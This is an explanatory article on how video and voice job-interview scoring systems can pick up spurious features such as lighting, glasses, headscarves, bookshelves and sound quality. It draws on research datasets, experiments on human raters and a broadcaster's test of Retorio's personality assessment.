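# Spurious features in deployed video and voice assessment models

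## How a recorded interview becomes a score

Video interview assessment is software that scores job candidates on traits, skills or job fit from a recorded or live interview. In its most familiar form, a candidate sits alone at a webcam or phone and records answers to questions shown on the screen. The software processes some mix of the picture, the voice and the words, and the employer receives a number or a profile along with the video. Employers buy these systems mainly to get through large numbers of applications early in hiring, and vendors also say the software judges people more evenly than human interviewers do. But journalists, researchers and applicants have reported scores that changed, or may have changed, with glasses, lighting, a bookshelf or an accent. How a bookshelf could affect a score depends on what the software takes from a recording and what its makers trained it to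 predict.

How common the practice is depends on what one counts. In a Greenhouse poll of 1,347 recruiters and hiring managers in five countries, published in November 2026, 52% said they already use structured AI interviews, according to Human Resources Director's *Employers turn to AI interviews as AI-driven applications surge* (2026). Greenhouse sells hiring software, and an "AI interview" can mean software that asks the questions, scores the answers, or does both. The UK Institute of Student Employers' *Student Recruitment Survey 2025* (2025) separates recording from scoring. It found that 52% of 124 employers used recorded video interviews in 2024/25. Of those users, 73% left the assessment entirely to people, 21% combined people and software, and 6% relied on software alone. So roughly one in seven surveyed employers used software in judging the videos.

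### From the camera to the shortlist

Vendors keep most of their algorithms proprietary, so academic systems are the easiest to examine. Booth, Hickman and colleagues (2021), in *Integrating Psychometrics and Computing Perspectives on Bias and Fairness in Affective Computing*, built one from mock interviews with 511 college students. Each student answered six questions for a hypothetical job, presented one at a time in random order. For each question, they had a few minutes to prepare and then recorded a video of one to three minutes. One question was about a recent difficult work situation and how the student had approached it.

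At least three trained raters then watched each student's videos, acting as the interview committee, and rated the student on five personality traits, perceived intelligence and hireability. The researchers averaged the ratings into one number per student and trait. This number is the label, the value that a model learns to reproduce. A label of 4 for conscientiousness reflects how conscientious the student seemed to a few people watching the videos, not observations of the student in a job.

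Software measured the recordings separately. It extracted about 250 visual features, including total body motion and facial action units, which are numerical codes for movements such as a raised brow. It also extracted 125 vocal features, including loudness, jitter and shimmer (small irregularities in pitch and volume), and coefficients that summarise how a sound's energy is spread across low and high frequencies. Nearly all the other features came from the words. IBM's Watson speech recognition service transcribed the interviews, and the researchers counted single words, two-word and three-word phrases, and words from a standard dictionary of psychological categories. They removed phrases whose words did not occur together much more often than chance would predict, which left about 7,500 verbal features.

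Naim, Tanveer and colleagues (2015) described an earlier system in *Automated Analysis and Prediction of Job Interview Performance*. They also combined facial, vocal and word features, from 138 mock interviews with 69 MIT students, and trained models to predict the weighted average of nine online workers' ratings. Instead of using automatic transcription, they paid people to type the transcripts, including "uh" and "umm", because they wanted reliable word features. This would hardly be practical for a company that processes millions of interviews.

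The 511-student system had some 7,877 features, about fifteen per student. For each video, the researchers computed summary statistics of the features, such as the median, range and standard deviation, and then averaged these over the student's six videos. Averaging smooths out differences between answers but preserves what is constant across them, including the student's habitual way of speaking and the distance between mouth and microphone, which affects the measured loudness of all six answers.

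The model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the data. Booth and colleagues tried forests of 10, 250 and 500 trees. A decision tree sorts people through a chain of yes-or-no splits on the features. For example, one split might separate students by whether their median loudness exceeds some value, and the next by whether they used a certain phrase. Each branch ends in a small group of students with similar labels, and the tree predicts the group's average label. The procedure keeps a split on loudness if it brings the predictions closer to the labels, whether the loudness comes from a student's voice or from a close microphone.

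Once trained, a random forest always returns the same score for the same features. If it scores two recordings of one person differently, the recordings or the features the software extracted from them must have differed.

Researchers check whether a model has learned anything that carries over to new people with a held-out test, which uses recordings from the same source as the training data but kept out of training. Booth and colleagues divided the students into five groups, trained on four and predicted the fifth, and rotated until every student had a prediction from a model trained without that student's videos. But all 511 were college students in the same study. If the more confident students had also tended to own better microphones, that pattern would have helped the model in the held-out group too.

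The score from a mock interview doesn't affect a hiring decision. In a real interview, an employer can use the scores to rank candidates, so that a recruiter starts at the top of the list, or can set a cutoff and reject everyone below it. A small error can change the outcome for candidates near the cutoff but hardly matters for anyone else. If the employer ranks candidates instead, an error matters when the recruiter stops reading before reaching the candidate. *Human Resources Director* reported that Greenhouse urges employers to have a recruiter review the scores before anyone advances or is rejected.

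### Spurious features and shortcuts

A spurious feature is a property of the recording that correlates with the score's target but is not part of what the score should measure. For example, if students in bright, tidy rooms received higher conscientiousness ratings in the training videos, brightness would help predict the rating, even though good lighting is poor evidence that someone meets deadlines.

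Shortcut learning is a model's reliance on a spurious feature because that feature predicts the training labels well enough. A model that had learned to link brightness with higher scores would give the same candidate, with the same answers, a lower score at dusk than at noon. Its developers might never notice if their held-out test interviews were recorded in the same mix of rooms as the training interviews.

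Psychologists who design tests have older terms for much of this. Booth and colleagues use "contamination" for irrelevant variation in a score and "deficiency" for relevant information the score leaves out. A speech recognition error can cause both, because the score then omits words the candidate said and reflects words nobody said. Booth and colleagues trace such errors by treating each hand-over in the system as a message sent to a receiver through a noisy channel. One such channel is the candidate's internet connection, whose bandwidth varies with income and social position, so the noise affects some groups more than others.

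Bias sometimes refers only to systematic error that affects groups of people differently. A spurious feature does not always cause bias in this sense. For example, if dim lighting lowers the scores of men and women equally often, comparing the two groups will not reveal the problem, even though individual scores are wrong.

### Language models as scorers

The newer systems work without a hand-picked list of features. Either a large language model scores the transcript directly, or a multimodal model scores more of the recording, taking in sound or images and usually text as well. *AVI-Personality* (Zhang, Shang and colleagues, August 2026) released a research dataset for building and comparing such scorers. AVI stands for asynchronous video interview, in which candidates record their answers alone. The dataset contains 3,876 videos from 646 adults in the United States, all native English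 speakers, who applied for a fictitious management traineeship and could record each answer only once.

Two of the six questions were ordinary interview questions, such as one about the candidate's greatest strengths and weaknesses. The researchers designed the other four to bring out one trait each, on the theory that a trait shows in situations that call for it. To judge agreeableness, they asked how people react when someone annoys them, and to judge conscientiousness, they asked about times when work or workspace was not very organised. At least three trained raters scored each person on a five-point scale whose points describe concrete behaviour, and the average again served as the label. Before the rating, the researchers excluded 51 participants for corrupted audio. That is sensible in a dataset, but an employer who receives a corrupted recording still has an applicant to assess.

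Zhang and colleagues then set up 27 scorers, which between them cover most of the current designs:

- General-purpose language models, GPT-4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored the answers as text without any training on the raters' labels.
- Other language models, such as one called PersonalityLLM, had further training for personality assessment.
- Speech models such as Whisper supplied the input for scoring from sound alone, and vision models did the same for the picture.
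- Six systems combined several channels.

The researchers put 452 people in the training set, 64 in a validation set for adjusting the models and 130 in the test set, keeping all of each person's videos in the same set. They measured error as the average squared difference between a model's score and the raters' average. The technology has changed, but this is the same type of held-out test as before, with human ratings as the standard.

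Spurious features have become harder to look for. The developer of a random forest can read through the list of inputs and delete a suspicious one. A model that receives raw video has no such list, and it receives the wallpaper and the hum of a fan along with the face and the voice. Zhang and colleagues themselves caution that vocal and visual signals can reflect recording conditions instead of stable personality traits. A scorer that works from the transcript alone never receives the wallpaper, but it depends on how accurate the speech recognition was. Language models can also, depending on their settings, return different scores for an identical transcript on two runs, so a single changed score is weaker evidence of a spurious feature in a language model than in a random forest.

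### Why vendors chose the Big Five

Many of these systems report personality, most commonly using the Big Five: openness (curiosity and interest in new ideas), conscientiousness (order and reliability), extraversion (sociability and energy), agreeableness (warmth and cooperation) and neuroticism (proneness to worry and low mood). Neuroticism is often reversed and reported as emotional stability, as it was in the 511-student study. Psychologists have tested the Big Five in many cultures and workplaces. A closely related scheme, HEXACO, adds a sixth trait, honesty-humility. Zhang and colleagues used HEXACO for their ratings.

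The Big Five appeals to vendors partly because of this research record, above all the link between personality and performance at work, and partly because they can present it as neutral. In *Does AI Debias Recruitment?* (2022), Drage and Mackereth, who work in gender studies at Cambridge, studied the marketing material of three vendors and found that the companies presented the Big Five as a way to judge candidates on personality alone, with race and gender taken out. They reject that reasoning, arguing that people express traits differently and that observers read the same voice or gesture differently depending on whose it is. They did not test the software, so their argument addresses the claim of neutrality but not how any particular score behaves.

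The Big Five traits also appeal to vendors because they suit almost any vacancy, so a vendor can sell the same model to every customer. Retorio tells customers in its *Frequently Asked Questions* that they can send out assessment links from day one, without first training the system on their own data. However, the research behind the Big Five rests largely on questionnaires with many items per trait. A score computed from a few minutes of video may carry the same trait name, but someone has to check separately whether it measures the same thing.

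### The vendors

HireVue sells recorded video interviews and other hiring tests. Its software once scored facial expressions along with speech and answers, but the company dropped the facial analysis, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*. *How HireVue uses AI to help employers evaluate the skills*, by the columnist Gene Marks, describes a later system that scores only the language of the answers, using models trained to replicate human evaluators. This system does not score answers to questions written by the employer.

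In June 2026, Hirevue added AI Interviewer, which holds a spoken conversation with each applicant (Hirevue, 2026). The software can score the replies against rubrics that describe weaker and stronger answers, and it gives recruiters a ranked list to review. Employers can set the questions, desired responses and scoring, according to Hirevue's *AI Interviewer* product page. The company reports more than 1,150 customers and 80 million video interviews.

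MyInterview was founded in 2016. When Drage and Mackereth studied it in 2022, it was selling video interviews with automatic transcripts, a Big Five "Personality Summary" and automated shortlisting. The Australian company Curious Thing was selling automated voice interviews in 2021.

Retorio, a spin-off of the Technical University of Munich, had by September 2025 turned mainly to AI coaching for sales, service and leadership staff, but it still offered its software for screening applicants. Its models use facial expression, gesture, speaking speed and language to produce a personality profile, and the software checks how well that profile fits the job, the company's culture and the existing team. Retorio trained the models on a dataset of over 12,000 people, using video clips that more than 2,500 observers had rated on the Big Five. It is unusually plain in describing the output as a prediction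 of the impression a person makes.

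## How appearance, room and sound quality enter the human ratings

Most of the other systems, like Retorio's software, learn from human ratings, so they predict the impression a person makes. If raters mark a candidate down because the microphone crackles, a model that reproduces their ratings well will also mark down other people with crackling microphones. Developers won't see this as an error, because they measure accuracy against the same ratings. How much it matters depends on how the raters worked and how strongly the picture and sound swayed them.

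### Fifteen seconds of YouTube

ChaLearn First Impressions is a public dataset made for a series of machine-learning contests. The organisers cut 3,060 YouTube videos of people speaking English to a camera into 10,000 clips averaging 15 seconds (Escalante, Kaya and colleagues, 2018, *Explaining First Impressions*).

About 2,500 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, then compared the clips in pairs. For each pair, a worker chose which person seemed more friendly, authentic, organized, comfortable and imaginative, and which they would rather invite to a job interview, or answered "don't know". Each adjective stood for one of the Big Five personality traits, so workers judged conscientiousness by whether a person looked "organized" or "sloppy". The organisers call the result "apparent" personality because nobody measured the people's actual personalities.

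The organisers fitted a Bradley-Terry-Luce model to turn 321,684 comparisons into scores. The model assigns each clip a number so that the probability of a worker choosing clip A over clip B is e^a / (e^a + e^b), where a and b are the two clips' numbers. A clip whose number is 1 higher than another's has a 73% chance of being chosen over it. The best-fitting numbers, put on a scale from 0 to 1, became the labels. A label doesn't show whether workers chose a clip for the person's manner or for the tidy room behind them.

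In a follow-up, the organizers had 12 people judge the same 100 pairs. The judges agreed more than chance on every trait, and most of all on conscientiousness (who was organized). The five trait labels explained 91% of the variation in the interview label, and conscientiousness had the largest weight. The interview label therefore depended heavily on who looked organized in a 15-second clip, and the room is one of the few cues viewers have for judging that.

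### What the scenery added to accuracy

Some contestants used the surroundings deliberately. For the first round in 2016, Gürpınar, Kaya and Salah combined features from the speaker's face with features from the whole first frame of each clip (*Combining Deep Facial and Ambient Features for First Impression Estimation*). They cropped the face and tracked it through the video, and ran the first frame through a network trained to recognise objects in photographs.

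The contest score was 1 minus the average absolute error, so a score of 0.902 means predictions missed the labels by 0.098 on average. The table compares the team's cross-validation results on the training clips with the score for always guessing the average label, which Escalante and colleagues report for the test clips.

| Input | Average of five traits | Conscientiousness | Extraversion |
|---|---|---|---|
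| None (always guess the average) | 0.881 | 0.875 | 0.878 |
| Whole first frame | 0.890 | 0.892 | 0.886 |
| Face | 0.902 | 0.899 | 0.909 |
| Face and first frame | 0.904 | 0.902 | 0.909 |

Adding the frame to the face cut the average error only from 0.098 to 0.096, but even that gain was useful in a contest where less than 0.004 separated the winner from this team in fifth place. The frame helped most with conscientiousness and openness and did not help with extraversion. For conscientiousness, the frame alone did nearly as well as the face.

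This is consistent with the workers having judged tidiness partly by the room. However, Gürpınar and colleagues note that the first frame also shows the speaker's face, hair and clothes. They didn't blank out the person, so it's unclear how much of the gain came from the room.

The team won the second round with Gürpınar, Kaya and Salah's *Multimodal Fusion of Audio, Scene, and Face Features for First Impression Estimation*, which added sound and scored 0.913 on the test clips. On the validation clips, combining the frame with one set of face features raised the conscientiousness score from 0.906 to 0.913, more than twice the earlier gain.

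These later figures need some caution because, according to Escalante and colleagues, about 84% of the validation and test clips came from a video that also supplied a training clip. A model could do well partly by recognising a person or a room from training. The team's face features scored 0.902 in the first-round cross-validation, which kept each person's clips in the same fold. Much the same features scored 0.910 on the validation clips, though a larger training set may account for some of the difference.

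Wicaksana and Liem, who entered the 2017 contest, measured movement only within the face, because measuring it across the whole frame also picked up camera shake and moving backgrounds. Their software still occasionally identified a face on a poster as the speaker's.

### Five raters for every answer

*To Trust, or Not to Trust?* (Leong, Roohr and colleagues, 2019) examined rater bias in a second dataset, which is closer to a real job interview. Chen and colleagues collected the data through Mechanical Turk. 260 people across the United States each answered eight questions for an imagined entry-level office job, with up to two minutes per answer. They recorded themselves indoors with their own devices, so lighting, backgrounds and sound varied.

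The same five raters scored every answer from 1 to 7, following guidelines for hiring recommendations, and their average became the label. Individual raters' scores correlated at 0.74 with the average. Averaging reduces the effect of one rater's quirks, but any dislike of echo that all five share would remain in the label.

Leong and colleagues discarded about 10% of the recordings because their software couldn't detect a dimly lit face or the audio was faulty. The remaining 1,887 answers, from 254 people, exclude many of the worst-lit and worst-sounding recordings.

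Two more raters then described each participant in nine categories. Two of the categories covered how much of the room was visible and whether the wall was blank, almost blank or covered with items. The others were gender, attractiveness, race, age, weight, facial stigma (such as a scar) and accent. A random forest used only these descriptions to predict whether an answer had scored above or below the median. Its "above" predictions were right 74% of the time, compared with 51% for random guessing.

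This result is hard to interpret because Leong and colleagues split the data by answer, so the same person could appear in both the training and test sets. Nine descriptions are nearly enough to identify one person out of 254, and the forest may just have learned which people tended to score well. Logistic regression, which gives each description its own weight and can't pick out combinations, was right 58% of the time. That figure is probably a better guide to how well the descriptions predict scores for someone who isn't in the training data. Most of the descriptions concern the person rather than the room.

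### How poor sound and picture affect judges

To tell whether raters react to the recording or to the person, experimenters play the same performance at different recording quality. Correlations in a dataset can't separate the two. Fiechter, Fealing and colleagues (2018), in *Audiovisual quality impacts assessments of job candidates in video interviews*, filmed four actors in short simulated Skype interviews for a legal secretary post. They then made a second version of each video with frozen frames, distorted colour and background static, but kept every word audible. Each of 97 online participants saw two good and two degraded interviews.

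On a ten-point scale of hireability, candidates averaged 6.91 with good picture and sound and 6.31 with poor picture and sound, a difference of 0.42 standard deviations (Cohen's d). In a second experiment, the researchers warned 96 new participants not to let video quality bias them. The effect was 0.47, so the warning evidently didn't help. The participants didn't have the candidates' CVs. The researchers degraded picture and sound together, so it is unclear which mattered more.

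Bild, Redman and colleagues, in *Sound and Credibility in the Virtual Court*, tested sound quality alone in three experiments with 593 people in 2021. In the first, participants heard two boys describe a trip to the cinema and a visit to the doctor, one in clear audio and one with an added echo. They rated the boy with the echo as less credible, reliable and trustworthy (d = 0.32). In the second, participants remembered fewer facts from the echoing account (d = 0.44), which suggests that poor sound could lower a rating by making the listener take in less of the answer.

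But poor memory didn't fully explain the effect. In the third experiment, participants read about a driver who had hit a child, then heard one witness for each side say how far away the car had been. Bild and colleagues analysed only the 118 of 205 participants who correctly reported both distances. These participants still rated the witness with poor audio lower (d = 0.55), and their judgements of guilt shifted towards the side whose witness had clearer audio.

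Similar effects appear for other speakers. According to Bild and colleagues, Newman and Schwarz found in 2018 that people judged scientists' conference talks more negatively when the sound had a slight echo, and rated scientists in a radio interview as less competent when there was background noise. The closest parallel to a recorded application is a 2025 study by the Yale psychologists Walter-Terrill, Ongchoco and Scholl. According to Barnstone's summary in *Replication of Superficial Auditory (Dis)fluency Biases Higher-Level Social Judgment* (2025), participants rated a job candidate more favourably when the application statement sounded clear than when it was distorted but still comprehensible.

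The effect may be smaller in actual hiring. *Assessing biasing factors in asynchronous video interviews* (Roulin, Koutsoumpis and colleagues, 2026) studied 626 mock interviews rated by professional hiring managers and 523 real interviews for competitive education programmes rated by trained raters. Recording problems were rare and only modestly related to the ratings. The experiments used obvious echo, static and freezing, whereas most real recordings are presumably better. Rare problems also can't explain much of the variation in a large set of ratings, even if they greatly lower the ratings of the few affected candidates.

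### Backgrounds have a less consistent effect

The evidence on rooms is more mixed. Cook, Thompson and Ross (2023), in *Virtual first impressions*, showed 167 people photographs of faces placed on six video-call backgrounds. On a seven-point scale, faces in front of a bookcase averaged 4.96 for competence and 4.63 for trustworthiness, compared with 4.41 and 4.38 in front of a living room. Happy faces scored 0.75 points higher on competence than neutral ones, a larger difference than that between the bookcase and the living room.

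The participants in this study judged only a still image, and each type of background was represented by a single picture. Studies with interview videos have found less evidence that backgrounds affect ratings. In *Does Background Type and Blurring Affect Performance Ratings in Video Interviews?* (Scott and Roulin, 2024), 276 people with hiring experience rated applicants who appeared in a bedroom, in a home office or with a blurred background. The background was not related to their first impressions or final scores, but answer quality predicted the final scores. Roulin and colleagues likewise found no relation between ratings and backgrounds that revealed a personal or protected status, though such backgrounds were very rare.

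Cook and colleagues suggest that differences in voice or gesture may have hidden the effect of the background in earlier video studies. That's possible, but real raters see and hear those differences too. A simpler explanation is that people rely on the room when they have little else to go on. If so, backgrounds affect the ChaLearn labels more than they affect ratings of two-minute interview answers, because the workers saw only 15 seconds of a stranger talking and had no job-related question to judge the answer by.

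### Biased labels and coincidental links

A model might give lower scores to people in cluttered rooms because the raters marked them down for the clutter, which would make the labels biased. But even if the raters ignored the rooms and their ratings were fair, the model could still learn to use the room if the people with the best answers happened to have tidier rooms, perhaps because they were older and had more space.

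More varied recordings, including good answers from cluttered rooms, would weaken a coincidental link between clutter and low ratings. They wouldn't fix biased labels, because the raters would mark down the new cluttered rooms as well. Fixing that bias requires different ratings, for example from people who read a transcript or don't see the room. Leong and colleagues suggest showing raters an avatar that copies the candidate's facial expressions, or estimating each rater's biases and correcting for them statistically.

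Stricter instructions to raters are a cheaper option, but the evidence that they work is weak. The warning in Fiechter and colleagues' experiment had no visible effect. When Roulin and colleagues compared standardized with unstandardized evaluation, standardization reduced the differences between the sexes but not those linked to other interviewee characteristics.

To test whether a label is biased, researchers can show raters the same answer in two settings, as in the sound experiments. If the ratings change, the label is biased. If the ratings stay the same but the model's score changes, the model has probably learned a coincidental pattern from its training data. A held-out test would not reveal either problem.

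In the ChaLearn data, the workers' choices put 56% of women above the average interview score, but only 49.5% of men. The figure was 54% for white people and 44% for African Americans. Men's chances of an above-average score rose with age, while women's peaked at 19 to 24. The people in the clips also behaved differently from one another, so these figures alone don't prove that the workers would have rated identical behaviour differently. The system that won the 2017 contest was trained on these labels and largely reproduced the age differences. Escalante and colleagues found the same age pattern for men in its predictions, while the peak for women moved to 25 to 32.

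### Could the room be evidence?

One objection is that some visible cues may reflect something real about a person. A conscientious person may well tidy the room and test the microphone before an interview. Fiechter and colleagues suggest that their participants may have disregarded the warning for this reason, taking poor quality as a sign of an unprepared candidate. Leong and colleagues also allow that some of their nine descriptions may be proxies for a relevant trait that their software didn't capture.

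Brunswik's lens model, a framework from psychology that Gürpınar and colleagues describe, separates the cues people use to judge a trait from the cues that go with the trait. Raters might use a tidy room as a cue for conscientiousness, but the cue is valid only if people with tidy rooms also tend to be conscientious by some other measure, such as a questionnaire or their record at work. The labels in the two datasets are only impressions, so neither dataset can show whether a cue is valid. The sound experiments can't show this either, because they found that raters misjudged particular speakers whose recordings the researchers had degraded, and a cue can mislead raters in such cases but still be right more often than not.

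Still, the case for using these cues in hiring seems weak. A poor connection or a crowded room may reflect low income, a rural address or shared housing as easily as carelessness, and a rater who sees only the recording can't tell which. Candidates who know about a cue can also change it. The bookcase in Cook and colleagues' study was a picture pasted behind the face, and faces shown with it still received higher competence ratings.

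The objection is stronger when an employer wants to predict impressions, such as those a salesperson will make on customers in video calls. The effect of the room and the microphone is then arguably part of what the score should measure. But the employer could give the new salesperson a good headset and a plain background.

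## The picture: glasses, headscarves, lighting and backgrounds

The evidence discussed so far concerns human raters and research datasets. In February 2021, journalists at Bayerischer Rundfunk (BR), Bavaria's public broadcaster, published a test of a commercial product, Retorio's personality assessment. The article appeared in German as "Fairness oder Vorurteil?" and in English as "Objective or Biased". Most later reports about glasses and bookshelves in AI interviews trace back to it.

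### How BR made the clips

The journalists could not look inside the software, so they chose the input videos and compared the resulting scores. Bayerischer Rundfunk's *Blackbox Reporting*, a guide to the broadcaster's methods for investigating algorithms, explains that its data team made several hundred clips in two ways. In one set, an actress answered the interview questions in different outfits, keeping her text and manner the same. For the other, video producers altered recordings of a diverse group of people. Both methods were meant to change one factor at a time.

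Re-recording an answer and editing a recording have different weaknesses. The actress wore real glasses, with real reflections and shadows, but nobody can repeat an answer exactly, and a slightly longer smile in one take might also affect the score. In an edited recording, the speech and expressions stay identical, so a different score must come from the edit or from randomness in the software. But editing can leave traces that ordinary videos lack, such as a fringe around the hair where the new background begins.

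### What changed the scores

Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* and a later roundup by Quartz, a business news site, describe the main results. The table combines the two accounts.

| Change | Person | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Glasses | White actress | Conscientiousness fell by nearly 10 points |
| Headscarf, no glasses | Same actress | Neuroticism fell considerably; openness and conscientiousness rose |
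| Darker video | Black woman | Agreeableness fell and neuroticism rose; four of the five scores fell |
| Bookshelf or picture behind the person | Asian man | Conscientiousness rose and neuroticism fell, both considerably, compared with a plain background |
| Altered sound | Not specified | Little effect |

Only the glasses effect has a reported size, and Quartz does not give the scale, which presumably ran to 100. The actress also changed her hair and clothes several times, with very different results.

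The entry for the darker video combines two reports. Inverse wrote that the woman scored as less agreeable and more neurotic, and Quartz wrote that four of an actress's five scores fell. If both describe the same clip, neuroticism was the only score that rose, and most employers would consider all five changes unfavorable. Inverse saw hints of racial bias in this. But showing that darkening hurts Black candidates more than others would require darkening videos of white candidates by the same amount and comparing the changes.

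The effect of such a change on a candidate's chances is also unclear. Retorio's software matches candidates to a particular job and team, so a higher score does not always help. According to Quartz, higher neuroticism counts as an advantage for some positions. A bookshelf could therefore improve the match for one vacancy and worsen it for another.

Changing the sound had little effect on the scores, which suggests that the larger changes after other edits were not a reaction to edited files in general. This is only a partial check, because an editor can change a soundtrack without recompressing the picture.

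The software may still have used the voice despite the weak effect. The audio measures that Retorio lists are speaking speed, the sentiment of the language and how engaging it is. A duller or noisier recording leaves all three nearly unchanged as long as the software still recognises the words. Retorio also tells customers that communication is 55% visual, 38% vocal and 7% verbal. Those percentages come from 1960s experiments by the psychologist Albert Mehrabian on how people judge feelings from single words and tones of voice. The experiments did not study how to weigh interview answers. Retorio also says its combined approach makes its model up to 14 times more powerful than purely verbal ones, a figure that may come from the same percentages, since 100 divided by 7 is about 14.

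### How much could be chance

Retorio tells candidates that results deviate by only around 9% when the same person takes the assessment in the morning and in the evening, but it does not define the percentage. If it means about 9 points on a 100-point scale, the drop of nearly 10 points when the actress wore glasses is about the difference one would expect if she had recorded her answers twice without them. The drop would be stronger evidence that glasses affect the score if it had appeared in most of her answers, but neither Inverse nor Quartz reports whether it did.

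This objection does not apply in the same way to the edited videos, because the person's behaviour was identical in both versions. A trained neural network normally returns the same score for the same file. If Retorio's software did too, the edit caused any difference in score, however small. The results for the bookshelf and the darker picture are therefore stronger evidence than those for the glasses and the headscarf. Quartz describes the bookshelf as part of a repeated interview, but Inverse calls the background fake, which fits BR's account of altered recordings.

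Submitting an unaltered clip twice would test the software's consistency. Nobody appears to have published the result of such a test for Retorio, so run-to-run noise can't be completely ruled out, even for the edited clips.

Selection is a further problem, because several hundred clips with five scores each produce well over a thousand numbers, and some large differences would turn up among them even if no factor had a consistent effect. BR itself describes the differences as considerable in some cases. Inverse and Quartz report on individual people rather than group averages, so their accounts don't show how much a bookshelf would change a typical applicant's score. The test also covered only one product at one time. By September 2025, Retorio was combining its own models with large language models, so the 2021 figures may no longer apply.

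Still, I would not dismiss the findings as noise, and Retorio did not do so either. Its public answer was that appearance does count.

### How a change in the picture reaches the score

A computer stores a video as a series of frames, each a grid of numbers for the brightness and colour of its pixels. Many systems first search the frame for a face and draw a box around it. They then place landmarks, which are points at the corners of the eyes, along the brows and around the mouth. The software uses the distances between these points and the texture of the skin to estimate movements such as a raised brow or a smile.

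Glasses can disturb this process because a dark frame close to the brow may pull a landmark out of place, and a reflection can hide an eyelid. A headscarf covers the hairline and often the edge of the jaw, which may shift the box around the face. The software would then record an expression the person never made, and the later stages would use it like any other measurement. According to Drage and Mackereth, Retorio used the program FaceReader Online together with the Big Five, so such errors are a plausible part of the explanation. They would not explain the bookshelf's effect, though, because the bookshelf is nowhere near the landmarks.

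Another possibility is that the model learned directly from the pixels. Retorio lists convolutional neural networks among its models, and Zhang and colleagues note that researchers have widely used such networks to learn features related to personality. A convolutional network slides small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. At each position it multiplies the pixel values by the weights and adds up the results. A very simple filter has the weights −1 and +1 for two neighbouring pixels. If the left pixel has a brightness of 80 and the right one 120, the result is

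(−1 × 80) + (1 × 120) = 40,

which marks an edge between shadow and light. If someone halves the brightness of the video, the pixels become 40 and 60 and the result is only 20. Suppose the next layer passes on only values above 30. The edge then disappears from everything that follows, even though the person's face has not moved.

A real network has many layers and learns its filters during training. Developers usually rescale the pixel values first, but if they apply the same fixed formula to every video, a dark video remains darker than the others. Adjusting each video to a standard brightness removes much of the difference but does not restore detail that the camera or compression has lost. In an underexposed video, that loss may be greater for people with dark skin, because their pixel values start lower and there is less contrast left between parts of the face.

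Image texture can affect scores even when the software has cropped out the room. In *Personality Traits and Job Candidate Screening via Analyzing Facial Videos*, Ouafi, Taleb-Ahmed and colleagues computed texture features, which summarise local patterns of light and dark, from a whole video of a face. Five regression models used these features to predict the Big Five scores, and another model used those scores to predict the ChaLearn interview rating. In such a system, a shadow or a pair of glasses that changes the texture can change the personality scores, and through them the interview score.

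The simplest explanation for the bookshelf effect is that the model received the whole frame. Retorio says it analyses gestures, which requires a frame wide enough to show the hands, and such a frame usually includes part of the room. The network could then have learned during training to associate shelves and pictures with higher conscientiousness ratings, either because the labels were biased or because the two happened to occur together in the data.

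The ChaLearn results make this more plausible. Gürpınar and colleagues predicted conscientiousness in that dataset nearly as well from a video's whole first frame as from the face. Conscientiousness was also one of the traits that scored higher when BR added a bookshelf to the background.

Video compression could also explain why a bookshelf in the background changes a score. Compression often has a limited amount of data for each frame, and a full bookshelf uses more of it than a blank wall, which can leave the face slightly blurrier. A model that used only the face could then return a different score. Testers could check whether the model responds to the background itself by swapping the background while keeping the pixels of the face identical.

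BR's journalists found a clearer case of a model reacting to an object when they tested four commercial image recognition services that rate how suggestive a picture is. Two of the services gave low scores to a bare-chested male reporter. When he put on a black bra, which covered more of his body, the same two rated the video as very suggestive, probably because their training examples linked bras with suggestive pictures. A model could learn to link glasses and bookshelves with personality in the same way.

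Nobody outside the company has publicly examined Retorio's model, so every explanation here of its scores is inference. The company's description shows that the software used facial expression and gesture, and BR's results indicate that something in the picture other than behaviour affected the scores. Those results can't show whether the cause was a misplaced landmark, a dimmer image or a learned association with the room.

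Later research systems make it even harder to trace how a candidate's room could affect the score. *Listening to the Unspoken* (Li and Hu, 2025) describes the system that won that year's AVI Challenge, a contest in scoring recorded interviews. The system converts video, sound and text into numbers and compresses them into one shared representation, which mixes any information about the room with everything else. Separate models then predict scores from each of the candidate's six answers, and the system averages the predictions.

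*PolyInterview* (2026) describes a platform for practising interviews in which a vision-language model (a language model that also accepts images) rates eye contact, facial expression, posture and gesture from the recorded video. Together with other evaluators that cover the rest of the performance, it produces 13 scores from 0 to 10. Even if the model is instructed to rate only posture, its input still includes the background, such as a bookshelf. An experiment would be needed to find out whether the background affects the rating.

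### "Just like in a normal job interview"

Retorio replied to BR that its assessment takes such factors into account, as a normal job interview does. In its longer explanation to candidates, in its FAQ, Retorio says some measurement error is even desirable, because applicants should try to make a good impression. It says a suit instead of an undershirt may allow conclusions about future behaviour, and empty beer bottles in the background may leave a different impression than a bookshelf.

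The comparison with human interviewers is reasonable for clothing, because interviewers do notice an undershirt, and a candidate for a sales job who wears one may have misjudged how to dress. The comparison is weaker for backgrounds. In Scott and Roulin's experiment, people with hiring experience rated applicants similarly whether they appeared in a bedroom or a home office, so a model that reacts strongly to a bookshelf may be more sensitive to rooms than an ordinary interviewer.

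The reply is also hard to reconcile with the company's other statements. Retorio says it includes only factors within the applicant's control. That may cover beer bottles, but a short-sighted person needs glasses, and many women wear a headscarf for religious reasons. Retorio lists religion among the characteristics by which it says its software does not systematically discriminate. In its *Template external applicant*, a letter for employers to send to candidates, the company describes the assessment as unbiased and compares the software to a colleague who is not influenced by gender, skin colour or dialect. Employers who buy such a product to correct the prejudices of ordinary interviews gain little if it takes the same irrelevant things into account.

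Retorio advises applicants to use enough light and a neutral background, preferably white. In BR's test, however, the same man scored lower on conscientiousness with a plain background than with a bookshelf or a picture behind him. A candidate who followed the company's advice might therefore have done worse than one who ignored it, which seems odd if the software rewards careful presentation.

Retorio checks for some kinds of bias by comparing the average scores of groups, such as Black and white people, and adjusts the scores if it finds significant differences. This could correct a model that rated Black people lower overall, but it would not show that one woman's scores fall when her video gets darker.

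### "Not an automatic filter"

Christoph Hohenberger, Retorio's co-founder and managing director, gave a different defence in MIT Technology Review's *We tested AI interview tools. Here’s what we found* (July 2021). He said he did not know the specifics of BR's testing methods, but that companies use Retorio as an aid alongside people, not as an automatic filter.

The one customer in that article, Mark Gray, supports him. Gray began using Retorio in a human resources job at the electronics company Airtame, hoping to reduce the bias that comes from small talk with candidates. He invited most candidates to record a Retorio interview regardless of how their first screening call had gone, and treated the result as one of many data points. Successful candidates went on to a skills test and then a live interview with the team, so there was quite a lot of other evidence to weigh against an inflated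 conscientiousness score before anyone was hired.

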